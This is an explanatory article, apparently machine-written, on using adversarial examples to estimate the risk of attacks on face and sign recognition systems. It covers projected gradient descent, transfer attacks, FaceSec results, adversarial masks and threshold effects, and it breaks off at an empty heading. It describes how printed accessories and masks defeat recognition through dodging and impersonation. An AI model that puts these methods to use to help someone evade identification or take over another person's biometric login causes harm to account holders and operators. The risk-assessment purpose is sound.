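# Using adversarial examples to estimate the risk of attacks on deployed recognition systems

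## How generated attacks are used to estimate risk

A recognition system identifies or verifies a person, an object or a sign from sensor data. Such systems are used to unlock phones by face, check callers' voices in banking services, and read speed limit signs from cars. Nearly every modern system is built around a neural network, a model trained on many labelled examples. The system also includes everything else that affects the final decision: the camera or microphone, the software that processes the signal, the rule for accepting or refusing, and any further checks.

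*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that in 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to alter an input slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. Testers now generate altered inputs with such methods, submit them to a system and count how many it gets wrong. An operator who wants to estimate how much harm attackers are likely to do to the system in use needs several other quantities besides this count.

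### Recognition and its ordinary errors

Verification is a one-to-one comparison: a person claims to be the owner of an account, and the system compares the face in front of the camera with the owner's stored record. Identification is one-to-many: the system searches a whole collection of records for the person in the picture. Detection means finding whether and where an object of some kind appears in a scene, as a car must do with a sign before it can read it. (Security engineers also use "detection" for noticing an attack, which is a separate matter.)

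A typical face verification system turns each of two images into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score from the two lists. If the score is above a set value, the operating threshold, the system declares a match. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) explain that a threshold is needed because sensor noise and variation in how people present themselves make any two captures of the same face slightly different. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold moves the false match rate towards zero and the false non-match rate towards one, a trade-off that NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) plots for many algorithms. Operators usually favour a low false match rate, since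 a genuine user who is rejected can try again.

Good algorithms do well on both. NIST's ongoing verification test covers more than 350 algorithms and sets a default false match rate of one in a million. At that setting, an Iris ID algorithm a little better than the middle of the field wrongly rejected about 1.1% of genuine comparisons between border photographs, according to *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* in the trade publication Biometric Update. Identification is more demanding because its false positives also depend on the number of people enrolled, which NIST includes in its notation for one-to-many searches. If each comparison had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a search through 10,000 records would produce at least one false match about 63% of the time.

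Testers measure the false match rate by comparing people with strangers' records, and none of these people is trying to get in, so the figures above don't cover attacks. NIST gives this gap as a reason for not relying on biometrics alone. Certification schemes therefore add a separate measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate. *Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025), an industry association's rules for certifying login products, defines it as the proportion of impostor attacks using one class of attack instrument that succeed. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends an attack accept rate below 7%. A product could meet both figures while accepting attackers several hundred times as often as it accepts random strangers.

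### Adversarial examples and how a generator makes them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or constructed so that a model gives a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An altered version $x'$ of a natural input $x$ is adversarial if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. For images, a common choice of $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The limit is meant to ensure that the right answer stays the same. A stop sign with slightly different pixels is still a stop sign, so a model that classifies it as something else has made a mistake.

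Attacks differ in the mistake they are meant to cause. In face recognition, a dodging attack makes the system identify a face as anyone other than its owner, which would suit a person on a watchlist. An impersonation attack makes the system identify the face as one particular person. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* that dodging attacks are easier because many wrong answers would succeed. Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. A digital attack changes the image or audio file, while a physical attack changes what the sensor records and has to survive shifts of distance, angle and lighting that a file never undergoes. Two early physical attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues used printed spectacle frames to mislead face recognition and stickers to mislead a road sign classifier.

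An attack generator is the algorithm that produces adversarial examples for a test. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard one. Projected gradient descent needs a loss function, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

1. Start from the original image plus a small random change within the limit.
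2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss. These directions come from the gradient.
3. Move every pixel one small step in its loss-raising direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed beyond the limit back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then perhaps begin again from a new random start and keep the worst result.

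In symbols, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct answer, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ is the projection. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can wander in steps of 2 but must finish between 92 and 108. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Against face verification, the attacker can put the similarity score in place of the classification loss and push it up to impersonate someone or down to dodge.

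The method searches locally, so it could miss stronger attacks elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked this on small image datasets by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other method that relies only on gradients would find much stronger attacks, but they allowed that isolated inputs with much higher losses might exist that such methods don't find.

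Projected gradient descent needs the model's gradient, so it is a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the model. An attacker without that knowledge makes a black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model they control and then uses it on the real target. This works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. The attacker can also query the target repeatedly and infer from its outputs which changes help. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make against an online service open to everyone, but harder to make against a login that follows the NIST guidelines, which disable biometric login after at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system also screens for fake presentations. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can develop the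 attack on that copy instead.

### The test loop

A test has two parts, an attack generator and an evaluator that judges whether each attack succeeded and turns the results into a score. The tester chooses a threat model, generates attacks, submits them to the system, and uses the evaluator to judge and score the results. If the score looks too good, the tester repeats the process with better attacks. The choices made at each stage can change the final score considerably.

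The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because, without it, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker could just rewrite the model. They favour assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing principle in cryptography, because a defence that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box one, but the reverse is not true. This assumption works well for testing whether a defence works at all, but less well for estimating the danger to one bank's app from the fraudsters who actually target it. Carlini and colleagues also say that the purpose of a test should determine its method.

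To generate attacks, the tester picks the algorithms, the number of steps and restarts, and the inputs to attack. Default settings are rarely enough, because researchers tuned them against older defences. The choice of inputs gets less attention than it should. For impersonation, the tester must decide which attackers to pair with which victims, and random pairs may understate the risk from a criminal who can look for a victim with a similar face.

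The tester next submits the attacks, and the main decision is how much of the system to include. A tester can feed files straight into the model, which is quick and repeatable, or hold a printed face up to the finished product. The FIDO Alliance requires the tested system to include capture, signal processing, comparison and decision. Testing the model alone doesn't show whether the attack would still work after being captured by the camera, or whether some other check would stop it. The tester also has to set the operating threshold and the number of tries.

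Success is fairly easy to judge for a login, because the system either let the attacker in or did not. It is harder to judge for a road sign. If the alterations are so heavy that a human driver could no longer read the sign either, the model has arguably made no mistake. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on how to treat inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. If a model misreads 10 of 100 clean signs, and an attack makes it misread 45 of the other 90 as well, the success rate is 50% when the tester counts only signs that the model first read correctly, and 55% when the tester counts every misread sign.

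The most common score is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the attacker's intended result, as the test defines it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. The threat model, success criterion and aggregation method together determine which probability is being estimated. The paper's examples come from tests of generative AI, but the reasoning also applies to recognition systems. If each try succeeds independently 20% of the time, an attack with one try has a success rate of 20%, while an attack that counts as successful when any of ten tries works has a rate of 89%. Both rates are correct, but they measure different probabilities, so using them to compare two systems would be invalid. Certification rules avoid this problem by fixing the aggregation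 method in advance. For remote face verification, the FIDO Alliance caps the accept rate at 7% for any single class of attack instrument and at 4% across all classes.

### Adversarial risk and the lower bound

A success rate describes the attacks that somebody ran. The theoretical quantity behind it is adversarial risk, the expected loss when each input is replaced by the worst permitted alteration of it. In the notation of Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, adapted slightly,

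$$AR(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sup_{x' \in N(x)} \ell\big(M(x'), g(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $g(x)$ is the true answer for $x$, $N(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations, and $\ell$ is the loss. The supremum is the highest loss any permitted alteration can cause, and the expectation averages this over inputs as they naturally occur. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted alteration causes a wrong answer.

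Worst-case measures are appealing because ordinary sampling misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random cases will pass a test of a million random cases more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who searches for the failure, however, may find it immediately.

The trouble is that nobody can usually compute the supremum. The permitted alterations of even a small image are far too numerous to try one by one, so testers run some finite set of attacks $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and take the worst result. Every attack returns one particular member of $N(x)$, and the highest loss among a few members of a set cannot exceed the supremum over the whole set:

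$$\max_{i \leq k}\ \ell\big(M(a_i(x)), g(x)\big)\ \leq\ \sup_{x' \in N(x)} \ell\big(M(x'), g(x)\big)$$

The inequality holds for each input, so it also holds on average. The expected result is therefore a lower bound on adversarial risk for any choice of attacks. Suppose projected gradient descent fools a model on 40 of 100 images and a different attack fools it on 35, with 20 images in common. Together they fool it on 55. A third attack might raise that total to 60 or 90, or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

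Adversarial testing differs from ordinary accuracy testing, where a random sample errs in both directions and the errors average out. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the measured risk as biased downwards and call the shortfall the model's obscurity to the attack. A low measured risk can mean that few adversarial examples exist, or that many exist and the attack was bad at finding them. The shortfall can be very large. With stronger attacks, the same researchers cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

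The bound holds only in expectation, so an estimate from a small sample of inputs can exceed the true value by chance. It also assumes that every attack stayed within the permitted set and that the evaluator judged success correctly. It applies to the worst case within one threat model and does not bound the harm that an operator will suffer.

### From a success rate to operational risk

Operational risk is the probability that an attack causes damage multiplied by the size of the damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach write it as

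$$\text{Operational Risk}(M) = P^{\text{dam}}(M) \times C^{\text{dam}}$$

and split the probability in two: the chance that the attacker finds an alteration that works, and the chance that nobody detects it, given that it works. Most published tests report something close to the first of these and leave the second to an assumption about how small an alteration has to be to escape notice.

Risk also depends on how likely an attack is to be attempted. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, observe that adversarial risk amounts to treating the worst alteration as certain. They would instead weight the loss in each situation by its likelihood. For a car, the situations would include regular fog and rain and, in their illustration, a 0.1% chance of an adversarial alteration on one of the street signs. Ordinary security practice has long worked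 in a similar way. The risk model in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which is not specific to machine learning, separates the likelihood that someone initiates an attack from the likelihood that the attack then has an impact. It then combines the overall likelihood with the severity of the impact.

An invented example shows how much these factors matter. A bank lets customers log in by face, and a laboratory reports that 80% of its attacks on the system succeed. The bank makes the following assumptions about one account over one year.

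| Factor | Assumed probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack on the account | 1% | 1% |
| The attacker is able to carry it out, given an attempt | 25% | 0.25% |
| The attack succeeds, given that the attacker carries it out | 80% | 0.2% |
| Nobody notices in time, given that it succeeds | 50% | 0.1% |

The 80% laboratory figure has now become an estimate of one damaging attack per thousand accounts per year. If each attack costs \$2,000, the operational risk is \$2 per account per year, or \$200,000 a year for a bank with 100,000 accounts. If attempts are ten times rarer than the bank assumed, the risk falls to \$20,000 a year, even though the technology is the same. Only one of the five numbers in the estimate came from the laboratory. The most uncertain of the others is probably the first, the number of attempts, because it depends on what criminals want.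 Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs, although researchers often study that case.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one is conditional on those before it, which is what "given that" means in the table. The last two rows are an example. Of 100 attacks that attackers carry out, 80 succeed, and suppose staff fail to notice 50 of the 100. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40 attacks that both succeed and go unnoticed, but the true number could be anywhere from 30, if staff missed all 20 failed attacks, to 50, if every unnoticed attack succeeded. The lower figure is possible because the successful attacks may be cruder and more visible. The bank therefore needs the share of successful attacks that staff fail to notice.

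The same goes for the 80% in the third row, which should be the success rate of the attacks that real attackers attempt and manage to carry out. If the laboratory used white-box digital attacks and the bank's attackers hold printed masks up to a phone, the right figure could be much lower. If the laboratory already used physical attacks made with ordinary equipment, the 80% already reflects some of the difficulty in the second row, and multiplying by 25% may count it twice. The first row also depends on the others, because criminals prefer systems that they expect to beat. If it becomes known that 80% of attacks on a bank succeed, the bank should expect attempts to rise above 1%.

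The size of the damage must also be estimated carefully. Klemenc and Trittenbach hold it constant, which is reasonable for choosing between two models that would do the same job. Schwerdtner and colleagues let it vary with the error. For example, a vision system does less harm by missing a pedestrian on ground where the car cannot drive than by missing a pedestrian and marking the same spot as clear road, but an attack success rate gives both errors equal weight.

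## The FaceSec tests of face recognition systems

The bank in the earlier example needed a success rate for the attackers it faces, but the laboratory gave it a single figure for all of them. FaceSec, a framework for testing face recognition published in 2021, produces a separate success rate for each kind of attacker. The attackers differ mainly in how much they know about the system. One of FaceSec's attacks, a patterned spectacle frame, comes from a 2016 experiment.

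### Printed glasses and the attacker's two goals

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues treated dodging and impersonation as separate problems for an attacker and tested both with printed spectacle frames. The frames cost about \$0.22 to print, and three of the researchers wore them in front of a camera. The attacks used full knowledge of two networks that the researchers had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other to recognise 143.

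Dodging worked in at least 80% of the photographs for every wearer and network, although one man had to change to larger frames because the ordinary ones never fooled the 10-person network. Impersonation was less consistent, with success rates from 16% to 100% across six pairs of wearer and target and an average of 68%. These figures count a success whenever the target was the network's most probable answer. A real operator would probably also require a minimum probability. When the researchers set one that kept false acceptances at or near zero, the average fell to 54%. Two pairs stayed at 100%, while the two weakest fell from 16% to 0%.

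### How FaceSec describes an attacker

Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC* (2021), write a test as

$$\text{Robustness} = \text{Evaluate}\big(S, \langle P, K, G, C\rangle\big)$$

Here $S$ is the system under test, and the letters in angle brackets describe the attack. $P$ is the type of alteration (the "perturbation"), $K$ the attacker's knowledge, $G$ the attacker's goal and $C$ the attacker's capability. The tester fixes all four, runs the attack on a set of photographs and gets one attack success rate for that combination. The tester can then change one letter at a time to see how much each assumption affects the success rate.

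The framework has four types of alteration. One is purely digital and uses projected gradient descent to change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The other three allow any colour, but only within a fixed area of the face. They are the spectacle frame, a set of stickers on the forehead and cheeks that covers about 20% of the image, and a face mask with a grid of 16 by 8 coloured blocks. The blocks are coarse because fine detail does not print well on cloth.

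The attacker's goal is dodging or impersonation, and the attacker's capability depends on time and money. Attackers with plenty of both make a new pattern for every photograph, while those with less use one pattern on a whole batch.

To describe what an attacker knows, Tong and colleagues treat a system as an architecture (the layout of the network's layers) trained on a set of photographs. Either part can leak. An attacker who lacks one uses a substitute to train a surrogate model, then makes a transfer attack.

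| Knowledge level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker builds the attack on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Neither part | Other architectures, trained on other photographs |
| Training set | The training photographs | Other architectures, trained on the real photographs |
| Architecture | The network's layout | The same architecture, trained on other photographs |
| Full knowledge | Both parts | An exact copy of the target |

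Transfer attacks often fail, so Tong and colleagues strengthened theirs in two ways. When the attacker does not know the architecture, the surrogate combines the outputs of the other four architectures in the study, on the reasoning that a pattern that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. They also added momentum, so each step of the search continues partly in the direction of earlier steps and is less likely to get stuck. The paper's appendix reports the effect of these changes. With the training set known, the success rate of projected gradient descent against one system rose from 35% with the best single surrogate and no momentum to 90% with both improvements. The success rate of stickers barely rose and never exceeded 6%. A black-box success rate therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as on what the attacker doesn't know.

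The framework leaves out attackers who query the target system, because Tong and colleagues considered the number of queries impractical. Sharif and colleagues, however, impersonated people on the commercial service Face++ with digitally drawn glasses after an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair of attacker and target. They had trained the service on only ten people. Still, an outsider who can query the system may do better than FaceSec's zero-knowledge attacker.

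### Five systems and 100 photographs

The researchers tested five public models of the period: VGGFace, FaceNet, and three sizes of ArcFace, labeled 18, 50 and 101. They tested each in two settings.

In the closed-set setting, everybody in the test is also in the training data, and the network picks the most likely of 100 people, with no operating threshold. Each person had 181 photographs, of which 150 were used for training, 30 for validation and one for the test. In the open-set setting, the task is verification, and the network has normally never seen the people in the test. Tong and colleagues tested 100 frontal photographs of 100 people, with another 100 photographs of the same people as the stored records. They set the threshold at a false acceptance rate (also called the false match rate) of 0.001.

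Most of the results that the paper emphasises are closed-set, so the 0.001 does not apply to them. Every rate in both settings is a count out of about 100. FaceSec defines dodging success as one minus accuracy, so a photograph that the system would have got wrong without the attack still counts as a successful attack.

### What the attacker gains from knowledge

These are the closed-set dodging results for the system with the most dramatic pattern and for the one that resisted best.

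| System and attack | Zero knowledge | Training set known | Architecture known | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, projected gradient descent | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| FaceNet, spectacle frame | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| FaceNet, face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |
| ArcFace101, projected gradient descent | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |
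| ArcFace101, spectacle frame | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| ArcFace101, stickers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| ArcFace101, face mask | 26% | 36% | 54% | 99% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker far more than knowing the training set. Their example is a sticker attack on FaceNet, which succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% when the attacker knew the training set. Knowing the architecture helped more in 19 of the 20 combinations of system and attack, but the gap in their example is the widest of the twenty. For the same attack on ArcFace101, the gap is four percentage points.

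In the one exception, projected gradient descent against ArcFace50 succeeded 90% of the time with the training set known, 87% with nothing known and only 81% with the architecture known. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attack less successful, since the attacker can ignore it. The 81% figure is probably lower because the attacker who knew the architecture had a single surrogate, while the one who didn't had an ensemble of four. The columns of the table therefore differ in attack method as well as in knowledge, and some of the figures for a known architecture are probably too low.

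Other details have the opposite effect. Tong and colleagues built their closed-set systems by taking the public pretrained model for each architecture and adding a final layer for the 100 people. They probably built the surrogates the same way, in which case an attacker who "knew the architecture" also started from the same pretrained weights as the target, which is much more than knowing the network's layout. The zero-knowledge attacker also had some relevant information, because the substitute training set contained other photographs of the same 100 people.

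The open-set results give some support to the worry about pretraining. Tong and colleagues used two versions of FaceNet that had the same architecture but were trained separately on different photographs. Stickers made on the second version fooled the first 15% of the time, hardly more than stickers made on VGGFace (13%). Stickers made on the first version fooled the second 1% of the time. A shared architecture did help projected gradient descent, which succeeded 94% of the time when the attack was made on the other FaceNet and 55% when it was made on VGGFace. For stickers, though, the jump from 1% to 92% may be due in large part to shared weights.

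*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) has since separated these factors in a much larger experiment, with 60 detectors trained to spot manipulated face images. The detectors covered every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, and attacks made using each one were tried on all the others. With AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, sharing the target's exact architecture raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, sharing its pretraining by 9 and sharing its training data by 3, which fits the FaceSec ranking. With an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing the pretraining added 21 points, the training data 19 and the architecture 13. Deepfake detectors decide whether a face is real, not whose it is, so the numbers may not carry over to face recognition.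 Still, there seems to be no single secret that operators should always guard most carefully.

FaceSec's knowledge levels also leave out the software that finds and crops the face before recognition. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that a mismatch in this step alone could cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 22%.

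All the figures in the table are for dodging. A bank that uses faces for login cares about impersonation, which succeeded much less often. In the closed-set impersonation tests, Tong and colleagues had each person try to pass for the next person on the list. When the attacker knew FaceNet's architecture, the success rate of stickers fell from 92% for dodging to 21% for impersonation. With zero knowledge, none of the three accessories succeeded more than 2% of the time on any system. In the open-set tests, accessories made on a surrogate succeeded at most 12% of the time, though projected gradient descent reached 70%. Attackers who choose victims who look like them may do better.

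### One pattern for many faces

A universal attack uses the same pattern on a batch of $N$ photographs. Tong and colleagues express it as a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{i \leq N}\ \ell\big(S(x_i + M\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $M$ restricts it to the permitted area of the face, $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is the person in it and $\ell$ is the loss. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss for every photograph in the batch, finds the lowest, and adjusts the pattern to raise that one. Suppose the losses on three photographs are 5, 4 and 0.2. The average is already high, but the system still recognises the third person easily, so the next step works on the third photograph. The aim is a pattern that fools the system on everybody in the batch.

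With batches of 20, the closed-set dodging results were as follows.

| System | Projected gradient descent | Spectacle frame | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15% | 23% | 9% | 56% |
| FaceNet | 21% | 62% | 61% | 91% |
| ArcFace18 | 8% | 8% | 0% | 67% |
| ArcFace50 | 5% | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| ArcFace101 | 3% | 2% | 0% | 67% |

Nearly all of these attacks succeed more than 90% of the time when each photograph gets its own pattern. Most become ineffective when 20 people share one pattern, but masks still work against every system. This matters for risk because one person with the necessary skill could design a mask, and many people without that skill could wear copies.

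However, the 91% for FaceNet is for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and the researchers tested each pattern on the same 20 photographs they had used to make it. The result therefore does not show whether the mask would work on other people or on new photographs of the same people.

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, answered much of this later the same year. They designed a single mask from photographs of 100 people, printed it on fabric and had 30 volunteers wear it while walking down a corridor past a security camera. The system counted a person as identified if it recognised them in 7 frames out of 10. It failed to identify 29 of the 30. The researchers knew the recognition model in this trial, but they saw a similar effect when they ran the recorded faces through models they had not used to make the mask. FaceSec's warning about masks has therefore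 held up well in a harder test than the original.

### A defence that worked against the wrong accessory

Tong and colleagues also used FaceSec to test a then-leading defence against attacks that use worn accessories. The defence involves training a network on photographs in which an algorithm covers part of the face with a rectangle and fills it with the most misleading colours it can find. It had protected VGGFace well against attacks using spectacle frames.

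After the researchers retrained all five systems in this way, masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of them. VGGFace kept an accuracy above 70% against frames and stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, the success rate of masks dropped from 100% to 24%, while the defence helped considerably less against frames and stickers. Someone who tested VGGFace with spectacle frames alone would have concluded that the problem was largely solved. The risk measured in such a test is a lower bound, as described in the previous section, and adding one more attack can raise it sharply.

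Zolfi and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the system digitally replaces any mask a person is wearing with a plain blue one. In their corridor recordings, this raised the share of frames in which the system correctly recognised the person from 6% to 57%. They had not designed their mask to get past the replacement step, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

### Simulated accessories and worn ones

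In the FaceSec tests, Tong and colleagues drew the frames, stickers and masks onto image files instead of having people wear them. They call such attacks "physically realizable" to distinguish them from physical ones. Simulation is much faster. They also argue that a simulated attack faces fewer constraints than a real one, so a system should be at least as robust against the real one.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't make the success rate an upper limit on the danger. It applies to the best possible simulated attack, which the algorithms used in the tests may not have found. A limited search tends to underestimate the best pattern, while simulation tends to overestimate how well a given pattern will work once somebody prints and wears it. Nobody has measured either error, so the 92% success rate for stickers on FaceNet could be too high or too low for a person wearing real stickers.

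Printing can greatly weaken an attack. Sharif and colleagues found that whole-face digital attacks changed each pixel by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would erase such a small change. Spectacle frames allow much larger changes that survive printing better, but their success rate at impersonation still fell from 100% on image files to an average of 68% when worn. This comparison is rough because the pairs of attackers and targets were different.

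The FaceSec tests also lack a control. Any covering makes a face harder to recognise, and a dodging attack succeeds whenever the system fails to recognise the person. For this reason, Zolfi and colleagues had their volunteers repeat the walk with several masks. The system recognised the person in 75% of frames with no mask, 53% with a plain blue mask, 55% with a mask of random colours, about 30% with a mask showing the lower half of somebody else's face, and 5% to 6% with the adversarial masks. None of the ordinary masks hid more than 5 of the 30 people from the system. The adversarial pattern clearly caused most of the drop, but covering the face accounted for a fair part of it.

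FaceSec offers no way to make this subtraction, though some of its results seem to need it. In the open-set tests on VGGFace, stickers succeeded between 48% and 56% of the time and masks between 67% and 72%, whichever of five surrogate models the researchers had made them on. If the patterns were exploiting something specific that the models share, one would expect those made on a surrogate closer to VGGFace to do noticeably better. The similar success rates suggest that VGGFace was bad at recognising partly covered faces. That is a real weakness, but an attacker might exploit it just as well with a scarf.

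More recent trials with real wearers have had mixed results. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that worked when worn and also worked against a model that was not used to build it. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), patterns on the faces of 20 participants moved their scores towards the threshold but not always past it.

### What zero successes in 100 trials allow

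Several FaceSec tests measured an attack success rate of exactly zero, but the true rate may be higher. For example, stickers never fooled the closed-set ArcFace50 when the attacker had zero knowledge of the system.

Let $p$ be the true success rate. If the trials are independent, the probability that all 100 fail is $(1-p)^{100}$. With $p$ at 1%, this is 37%, so a run of 100 failures would be unremarkable. With $p$ at 3%, it is just under 5%. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability is exactly 5%:

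$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

When an attack never succeeds in 100 trials, the data rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3% (3 divided by the number of trials). For a bank, a 3% rate would mean 30 break-ins per thousand attempts. One success in 100, as with zero-knowledge stickers on FaceNet, is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%. To show that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, the level at which Tong and colleagues set false acceptances, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

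The 3% limit assumes 100 independent trials, but the universal attacks used one pattern for each batch of 20 photographs, so the 100 photographs share only five patterns. If the search for a pattern goes badly, the attack may fail on all 20 photographs in the batch. If we cautiously count each batch as one trial, the limit for the three zeros in the sticker column above becomes $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or about 45%.

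The calculation also accounts only for sampling error, not for a badly made attack. In the appendix, the universal sticker attack on the open-set ArcFace50 succeeds 100% of the time with batches of 10 but 0% with batches of 20. With batches of 20, it still succeeds 99% of the time on ArcFace18 and 97% on ArcFace101. A failed search or a misprint seems far more likely than ArcFace50 becoming immune when the batch size changed.

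### Success rates without a distribution of attackers

The output of FaceSec is a set of conditional success rates: if the attacker has this knowledge, goal, capability and accessory, the attack succeeds this often. To get the overall chance that an attempt succeeds, an operator has to weight these rates by how common each kind of attacker is:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{a} w_a\, r_a$$

where $r_a$ is the success rate for attackers of type $a$ and $w_a$ is the share of attempts that come from them. FaceSec provides the $r_a$ and none of the $w_a$.

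The weights can matter more than anything in the table. Stickers on FaceNet have rates of 1%, 1%, 92% and 100% at the four knowledge levels. If an operator thinks that 90% of attackers know nothing, 5% know the training set, 4% know the architecture and 1% know everything, the overall rate is 5.6%. Another operator uses a popular public model and thinks that 45% of attackers will know nothing, 4% will know the training set, 50% will guess the architecture and 1% will know everything. For this operator, the same laboratory results give an overall rate of 47%.

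Attackers also choose their methods, so the weight each method should get in an estimate of risk depends on its success rate. An attacker with zero knowledge of FaceNet would not use stickers that work 1% of the time if a mask works 30% of the time. An average over the types of accessory would therefore understate the risk from any attacker who has read the results.

The same applies to the choice of surrogate. When Mamede and colleagues averaged over all the surrogates an attacker might have used, their two attacks succeeded 7% and 20% of the time. When they instead took the best result for each image, from either attack and any surrogate that shared neither the target's architecture nor its full training set, the success rate rose to 64%. An attacker would need feedback from the target, or many attempts, to find out which version works, so 64% is an upper limit for that collection of surrogates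 and attacks. The risk estimate should be near the lower figures if an attacker gets only one attempt, and closer to 64% if they can keep trying without being locked out.

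## Face recognition attacks measured in biometric error rates

Most of the main FaceSec results did not use an operating threshold. A login system does, and the same attack can succeed or fail depending on where the operator sets it.

### One set of scores, two thresholds

Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of different people. Ten pairs score 0.30 or more, and one of those scores 0.40 or more. A threshold of 0.30 then gives a false match rate of 1%, and a threshold of 0.40 gives 0.1%. The tester next runs ten attacks, which produce these scores:

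0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52

A dodging attack succeeds when its score is below the threshold, and an impersonation attack succeeds when its score reaches the threshold.

| Attacker's goal | Success at a false match rate of 1% | Success at a false match rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 40% | 80% |
| Impersonation | 60% | 20% |

The attacks are the same in both columns. The stricter threshold doubles the success rate of dodging and cuts the success rate of impersonation by two thirds, so a published success rate is hard to interpret without the threshold.

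The success rate of dodging is the false non-match rate on attacked images, so it should be compared with the false non-match rate on clean images at the same threshold. If a system rejects 5% of genuine comparisons on clean images and 12% on attacked images, the attack adds about seven percentage points.

In tests on commercial services, an attack's success rate can depend heavily on the match threshold. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, used a generative model to make faces that look unlike a chosen person but that a recognition system matches to that person. In one test, they made men's faces to match photographs of women. Amazon's face comparison service accepted 93.9% of them at its default threshold of 0.8, but only 13.7% at 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. These thresholds are points on Amazon's own confidence scale, not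 false match rates, so they can't be applied to other services. *ReFace* (2022) tested the same Amazon service at 0.5, but gave that as the default.

The attack also requires more comparisons than the 100 per victim that Kim and colleagues emphasise. The attacker must first compare 100 prepared images with one another on the same service, which takes up to 10,000 comparisons but only has to be done once. Without this step, the success rates fell to 69.3% and 0.4%.

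### Thresholds copied from other studies

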